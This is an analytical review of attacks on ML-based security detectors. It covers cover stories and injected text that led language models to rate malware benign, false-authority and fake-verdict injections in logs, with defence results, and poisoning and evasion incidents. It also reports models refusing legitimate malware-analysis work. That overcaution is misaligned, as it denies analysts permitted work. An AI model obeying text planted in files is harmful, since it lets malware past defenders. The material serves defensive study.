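The cover story succeeded more often when it plausibly explained the evidence. Gemini rated 40% of the programs benign when an earlier version claimed only a harmless academic purpose, and 83% when the story accounted for their suspicious features. Like much Windows malware, security software monitors other programs and records the screen. The story fits the Linux samples less well because they were mostly closer to botnet malware for small connected devices.

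GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated the altered malware benign, but they often rated it suspicious instead of malicious, which could delay an investigation. The table may overstate this effect because it counts every program that Gemini originally rated malicious, even if the other model had not. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both with and without the story. The researchers designed their edit to preserve the malware's behaviour but did not run the altered programs to check that it did.

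Other studies tried to make models refuse. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to interpret obfuscated code. Misleading comments, legal threats and references to weapons had no effect in any of seven tests, and the model identified them as unused code or prompt injection. Opus and the related Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs when the code contained readable functions that worked like malware. But when the malware was heavily disguised, Opus analysed it fully.

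These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the Hades comment might do little against some models. They also show that refusals can be a problem even without an attacker, because malware analysts routinely work with code that looks like malware. In *Acoda* (2026), two older and much smaller code models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B, each refused in some, but fewer than half, of 30 runs after the researchers added dangerous-looking code that never executes.

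### Alert analysis and the effect of simple defences

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, on artificial log entries. The model had to classify an entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each task used 120 malicious entries and 80 benign ones. An attack succeeded if it produced a benign label, a misleading summary or advice to do nothing.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never produced a benign label in the classification task, and instructions disguised as encoded text failed in every task. Text that falsely claimed the authority of a security administrator did work, as did text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict. The table shows how often these two succeeded without a defence and with three simple ones.

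| Task | Injected text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspect phrases removed | Marked, with fixed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | fake verdict | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | fake verdict | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
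| Recommend | fake verdict | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The best defence varies with the task. Restricting the model to fixed answers gave the lowest average over all the attacks, but against false-authority attacks on classification it did worse than marking the fields. A fixed list of answers prevents misleading prose, but the model can still choose the wrong answer from the list.

Pandey and Bhujang report that fixed answers reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Half of the attacks in that average hardly worked even without the defence, and an attacker would not choose those. With only the more successful text for each task, the average falls from 68% to 30%, which is still a cut of more than half but leaves a much larger risk than the 11.8% average.

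The study also shows that such results go out of date quickly. The researchers' simulated analyst, based on earlier publications, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time when a model classified undefended logs. The success rate against the real model was 0%. The study's own results, which come from one small model, may be an equally poor guide to newer models.

### Separating claims from facts

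Warning the model also made the cover story less effective, but Gemini still rated 15 of 35 malicious programs benign, down from 29. Choi and colleagues had told it that strings and metadata come from a possible attacker and that it should verify any claims a file contains about itself. The test contained only malware, so it doesn't show how many genuine security products the warning would cause the model to flag. The researchers also did not adapt the cover story to the warning, which an informed attacker would try to do.

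Choi and colleagues propose checking claims before they reach the model. The toy detector already does this for one feature, because it counts a signature only if it is valid. A language model given the string "signed by a trusted company" from a file can't tell from that text alone whether the claim is true, because the file's author could have written it. Under the proposal, ordinary software would check the signature and report separately whether the claim is verified, unverified or contradicted. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

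Such checks also depend on what the verified fact proves. Zscaler describes an attack in May 2026 in which criminals published 84 malicious package files through a software project's own build system. Each file had a valid record of where and how it was built, because the criminals had taken control of the build process. A model correctly told that the origin was verified might still have reached the wrong verdict.

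Zscaler also advises vendors to escalate a file when the model refuses or gives no verdict, and never to treat either result as a pass. This stops a refusal from letting malware through, but an attacker can overload analysts by submitting harmless files that make the model refuse. If analysts can investigate 100 alerts a day, 1,000 such files would occupy them for ten days. A vendor could run refused files through a conventional detector, which doesn't react to the meaning of the text, before escalating them to analysts.

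Defenders can also treat instructions to an AI as a sign of malware, as Koi's scanner did. An attacker must then weigh the chance of fooling one tool against the chance of alerting another. But *CASHEWS* (2026), which prepares JavaScript packages for analysis by a language model, assumes that harmless packages may contain similar text, so such text alone doesn't prove malice. For example, a library for testing chatbots might contain many such instructions.

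The obvious precaution for tools that can act is to restrict their permissions. An agent without permission to delete alerts can't be tricked into deleting them, but it also can't clear false alarms without a person's approval. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Pandey and Bhujang tested a tool that could take actions, so their success rates cover wrong verdicts and bad advice, not the damage an agent might do.

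## How well the scheme describes attacks outside the laboratory

The malware writers who addressed text to AI analysts only had to guess that a language model would read the file, and didn't need the model's weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that most attackers rely on simple tricks and educated guesses in this way, while researchers mostly study attackers who optimise against a model. If they are right, a scheme that grew out of that research might describe experiments well but real attacks badly.

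### The evidence about gradients

Some evidence about attacks outside the laboratory comes from a commercial phishing detector that inspects images of web pages. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to fool a model. The 100 pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, company names in an unusual style, and sometimes no logo or name. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires the attacker to compute a gradient.

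However, this sample would omit any page that fooled the detector into passing it as safe, because the detector sent analysts only the pages it was unsure about. An attacker who used gradients well would produce such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how someone made a particular page without asking that person.

Simple methods also did well in two contests. In 2020, contestants had to disguise 50 malicious programs. The winners hid each one inside another program and got all of them past every detector, including the winning defence, which stopped 77% of the malware submitted. In 2021, the task was to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned scores. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and used the fewest queries, but they finished on day 42,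 while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its queries and may have spent little effort on them. Nobody recorded the hours each team worked, so the results don't show which attack took the least effort, but they do show that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort.

At Facebook, the classifier that inspects a post's content is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The other three check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response next time. An attacker who had the classifier's gradient would still have to get past the other three layers.

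The attacks studied in research look quite different from those outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% covered only neural networks and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Attackers weigh costs against benefits, and take the cheapest route to their goal.
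2. Simple tricks get past real products often enough, and cost less than learning enough about a model to compute its gradient.
3. Attackers therefore seldom compute gradients, and vendors are right to deal with simple tricks first.

The first premise is plausible for criminals who want to make money. It is less obvious for governments, though Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even governments have limited resources. Whether the second premise holds depends on the product and the date. Once Google published the weights of the file-type model that Gmail was using, attackers could compute the model's gradient with almost no effort.

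### Replies to the argument

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, defended the economic view on Twitter in 2022. He wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common mark for the vendor to recognise, not finding an altered file. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, whose work on evasion underlies much of the scheme, replied that his group had never tried to bypass a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read raw bytes, are much less secure than others.

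Apruzzese and colleagues think both men have a point, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and researchers often study subtle ones. That seems right, since a vendor can learn to recognise a disguise that appears on thousands of computers but has much less data to learn from when a spy sends one file to one ministry.

Nasr and colleagues reply differently, assuming that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, by trying random changes and keeping the best, so that the gradient mainly saves time. This is true of the toy detector, where a malware author can find the three-string disguise by calculation or by trial. But an attacker can search this way only if they can test the results, so the reply doesn't cover someone who crops a logo without testing anything.

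Another reply is that the easiest method of attack changes as vendors block old ones. Once cropped logos stop working, phishers will look for another easy trick, and published software may eventually put gradient methods among the easier options. The advice to deal with simple tricks first still holds, but there is reason to keep testing for other attacks.

Later work has mostly repeated the original argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it, and so does *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for network detectors. The 2026 paper relies on Apruzzese's earlier work on whether intruders use gradients, so it adds little independent support. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box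 Attacks* adds some, finding that attacks reported to succeed over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries are less effective against real cloud services for image recognition.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. It is also more a criticism of what researchers choose to study than of the scheme, because a cropped logo is easy to characterise as an integrity attack at deployment by someone who controls the page but has no inside knowledge.

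### Incidents from 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber published a way to evade Cylance's antivirus product. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that such attacks already work on deployed neural networks. The researchers had reverse-engineered the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. Adding strings from the game to malware made the model score most of it as harmless, which is the same kind of disguise as in the toy detector example. The researchers knew a great deal about the model but didn't need a gradient.

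The same year, researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They collected enough scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to learn what kinds of email would score well. The flaw is recorded in the public list of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if flaws in learned models routinely received such entries. They expected the practice to introduce machine learning researchers to the concerns of people who run systems.

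Both of these were demonstrations by researchers, but the attacker in the third case is unknown. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a burst of uploads to VirusTotal. All the samples had the same compile time, and somebody had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants of one original. According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the record, several vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware although most of them wouldn't run. The copy in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), has the milder wording that the variants would not always run.

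According to the record, the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognise the family. That is a reasonable inference, but the vendors' labels alone don't show that any model performed worse. They also don't show the uploader's aim, which could have been to confuse detectors, waste analysts' time or simply try out the tool.

An uploader may also have more influence over labels than this case suggests. In a research demonstration, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues put small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag the apps, which corrupts the labels for everyone who trains on those verdicts. An attacker who can't set a label directly may therefore still be able to make antivirus engines produce a false one.

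The table adds the cases from 2025 and 2026 that appeared earlier.

| Incident | Stage | Goal | What the attacker knew | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019 | deployment | integrity | much of the model, from reverse engineering | add strings and test them offline |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | deployment | confidentiality, as a step towards integrity | scores, but no weights | send email and read the headers |
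| VirusTotal variants | training | unknown | unknown | upload files |
| Skynet malware, 2025 | deployment | integrity | that a language model might read the file | write text into the program |
| npm package, 2025 | deployment | probably integrity | the same | write text into the package |
| Hades packages, 2026 | deployment | integrity or availability | the same | alter published packages |
| Mac malware with fake system messages, 2026 | deployment | availability | the format of AI analysis tools, or a good guess | write text into the program |
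| Malicious model files, 2026 | before delivery | harm to the computer that loads the file | nothing about a detector | publish a model |

None of the attacks from 2025 and 2026 needed a gradient, though there is little evidence that the planted text worked. The scheme describes the stage and the attacker's abilities well in most rows. It describes the goal less well, because investigators can see what an attacker did but must guess why. It also fits the malicious model files poorly, since they use the model only to deliver an attack on a computer.

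### Recording the steps of an attack

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the VirusTotal case. ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, which security teams use to describe ordinary intrusions. Each technique, or method of attack, belongs to a tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that point. For example, looking for a company's technical blog posts is a technique under reconnaissance.

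ATLAS therefore records a case as a sequence of steps. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the record, divides the incident into four: the actor obtained the rewriting tool, made the variants, uploaded them and so contaminated the data. A record of attributes would instead show that the attack acted on training data, that the attacker could add samples, and that the goal is unknown.

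The sequence is more useful to a security team that wants to interrupt an attack, because each step is a separate chance to stop it. VirusTotal might notice the burst of uploads, and a vendor might discard near-identical files before training. The attributes are more useful for comparing attacks or testing a defence. Two attackers can follow the same steps even if one has the model's weights and the other has only a surrogate, or if one adds two strings and the other adds a thousand. Another ATLAS case, in PromptRiskDB's copy, describes researchers who used gradients on a surrogate to build malware that mostly got past an antimalware model. To judge a defence against them, a vendor would also need to know how closely the surrogate matched the target and how many files the researchers tried.

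Inclusion in ATLAS doesn't independently confirm that an attack happened as described. Trend Micro, for instance, says it submitted a case about the poisoning of a cloud-hosted model, and that the case is "based on a real-world data poisoning attack". Anyone counting real attacks would have to check the evidence for each entry and leave out the demonstrations.

### The gaps named in 2021

Researchers can also use a scheme to find combinations of attributes that nobody has studied. Rosenberg and colleagues did this with theirs and named several gaps in work on security detectors. The studies described in earlier sections have filled some of these gaps.

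| Gap in 2021 | Work available now | State of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a trigger | backdoors in Windows, Android and PDF detectors, some in real apps | largely filled for malware |
| Resource exhaustion | slow inputs for vision and language models | still open for detectors |
| Model extraction | copies of malware classifiers and antivirus products | largely filled for attacks, not for defences |
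| Flaws in learning software | searches for malicious model files | partly filled |
| End-to-end attacks on networks | some attacks that start from real packets | partly filled |
| Measures of robustness | guarantees for a number of changed bytes, tests on working files | partly filled, with no accepted measure of cost |

The survey does not fully explain why researchers tried backdoor attacks on malware classifiers. Severi and colleagues published theirs in 2020, before the survey appeared, and other researchers might have tried triggers without it because triggers were already popular in work on images.

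A gap in the scheme also doesn't show whether filling it would matter. Resource exhaustion may have remained a gap because it is hard to test or because attackers have easier ways to overload a system, and the scheme doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

More seriously, the gaps named in 2021 did not include attacks that use text addressed to a language model, the method in four of the five recent cases in the incident table. The scheme could reveal only missing combinations of its existing values, such as a trigger and a network detector, and it had no value for a sample that contains instructions.

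### Whether two people would write the same record

Comparisons and gap reviews both depend on different people characterising an attack in the same way. But even within one paper, Rosenberg and colleagues call the same poisoning attacks on face recognition black-box in one sentence and white-box in another.

Apruzzese and colleagues found similar confusion across papers. Shan and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, while Hui and colleagues call nearly the same attacker grey-box. For Co and colleagues, a black-box attacker has no access to substitute data, but for Suya and colleagues, one may already have local models trained for the same task. Suya and colleagues also write that the attacker has no access to the target model but has access through its query interface.

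Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. Naming the component is an improvement, but "limited" covers as many different attackers as "grey-box" does. A description such as "knows the features but not the weights" would be clearer.

The usual way to measure consistency is to have two people code the same cases separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

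κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

There seems to be no study of how consistently people classify attacks on security detectors. The closest is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents. Its two coders chose the same main class of attack in 79% of the cases they compared, with a κ of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed much less about which part of the system a safeguard protects (41%, with a κ of 0.37).

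These figures cover only records that both coders found. For safeguards, one coder produced 412 records and the other 218, with 172 in common, or 38% of the 458 distinct records. Some of the difference may come from one coder splitting a safeguard into several entries that the other recorded as one, but the κ of 0.37 still leaves out much of the disagreement.

Other studies in the field report good agreement, but they didn't ask coders to characterise attacks. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) gives a κ of 0.71 for interviews with practitioners and 0.85 for their drawings, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) measured agreement on survey answers. Apruzzese and colleagues had two people review each of the 88 papers they studied and settle differences in meetings. That makes individual mistakes less likely, but we can't tell from the settled answers how often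 the reviewers first disagreed. Apruzzese and colleagues also found the papers' threat models so unclear and varied that they declined to draw any trends from them.

In a study of detectors, coders would probably agree more often about the stage of an attack than about the attacker's knowledge, since papers usually state whether an attack alters training data but often omit part of what the attacker knows. Coders could still disagree about the stage. For example, the attacker who slowly raised the traffic monitor's threshold acts on training data, but Rosenberg and colleagues would class the attack under inference. Written rules for such cases would help, and coders should be able to answer "not stated" instead of guessing.

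### Costs, and who bears them

Apruzzese and colleagues object that threat models leave out cost, which determines whether an attack will happen. They propose that researchers first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with the attacker's expected benefit. The likelihood and the possible damage then give the risk, which the defender weighs against the cost of a countermeasure.

Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance each year that malware with added strings will cause £50,000 of damage, and a 0.5% chance that a gradient attack will cause £500,000. The expected annual losses are £15,000 and £2,500. If a complete defence against either attack costs £10,000 a year, only the defence against added strings is worth buying, although a gradient attack would do ten times as much damage.

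The defender can be two parties, a vendor and its customer, with different reasons to spend money on defence. If ransomware gets past an antivirus product and the customer pays the ransom, the criminal gains what the customer loses, but the vendor may lose almost nothing if its contract excludes liability.

The likelihoods in such a calculation are hard to find. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks to language model applications with a ranking from recorded incidents. The weighted κ was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Because people don't report every incident, the comparison can't show which ranking is the better guide.

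The same disguise can take few resources for one attacker and many for another, so the scheme probably shouldn't record the burden on an attacker in a single field. Besides the number of queries, a record can include the hours of expert work, the equipment and the consequences of a failed attempt. For example, a query that gets an account suspended sets an attacker back more than one that goes unnoticed.

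### The surrounding system

Apruzzese and colleagues also want descriptions of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability to cover every component of a system. Someone who knows a model perfectly but not the software that prepares its input has only limited knowledge of the system. The scheme allows for this, because Papernot and colleagues had already extended their analysis to the whole data pipeline. But outsiders rarely know what the other components are. A researcher attacking Facebook's classifier could write "unknown" for the other three layers, which would at least warn readers not to treat the classifier's error rate as that of the whole system.

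A phishing page that gets past the filter must still persuade its victim, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should study whether such pages fool users as much as they fool models. A page with every logo removed might evade a detector but earn the phisher nothing because it persuades no one.

Another proposal, from Apruzzese and colleagues, is to reserve "evasion" for the goal of getting past a detector by any method, as in ordinary security. A backdoor would then be one way to achieve evasion. This is closer to how attackers think, but researchers would need a new word for altering a sample at deployment. Recording the stage and the desired error separately avoids the problem, because both attacks are then listed as aiming for a missed threat, but only the backdoor is listed as involving training.

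### Security policy

When NIST published the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) objected that it described attacks without reference to a security policy, the statement of what a system must protect. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* gives the example of a camera that counts people and sometimes misses anyone in a winter hat. If the camera guards a door, someone in a hat could follow an employee inside, which would violate the policy. If it counts customers in a pharmacy queue, the same mistake only makes the count less accurate, even if someone designed the hat to fool the camera.

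The example also applies to malware detectors. One company may forbid a program that controls computers remotely, while another uses it for technical support. If someone gets the program past the detector, the detector has missed a threat at the first company but made the correct decision at the second.

The stage, the attacker's knowledge and the changes to the file are the same at both companies, so a record can describe them without mentioning the defender's policy. Describing the goal requires the policy, because a detector's error counts as harm only relative to what somebody wanted the detector to do. A record should therefore name the rule that the attack breaks.

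SEI also prefers to define an adversary by what they have permission to do, because a defender can know this without knowing anyone's intentions. This helps in the VirusTotal case, where nobody knows why the actor uploaded the variants. But VirusTotal allows people to upload files, so the uploader would count as an adversary only if the vendors had a rule against flooding the service with artificial variants.

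NIST declared the 2019 draft obsolete in 2023 when it published a replacement. The current edition, NIST (2025), covers more of the system than academic work on misclassification usually does, including control of source code and attacks through suppliers. It defines availability as timely and reliable access, which matches the wording SEI recommended. But it still uses "privacy" for stealing a model, although SEI had questioned treating privacy as a kind of confidentiality.

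One of SEI's examples still has no obvious place among the six capabilities in the current edition. Many companies check a deployed model against a benchmark, a fixed set of samples with known answers. An attacker who alters the benchmark can make a working model appear to be failing, so that the company wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model appear to work. Suppose the vendor of the toy detector tests it each month on 100 malicious files, and it misses 30. If an attacker replaces those 30 with files the detector catches, the reported detection rate rises from 70% to 100% and the vendor sees no reason to retrain. The attack does not change the detector's weights, its training data or the malware it receives, so the record would have to name the benchmark as the target.
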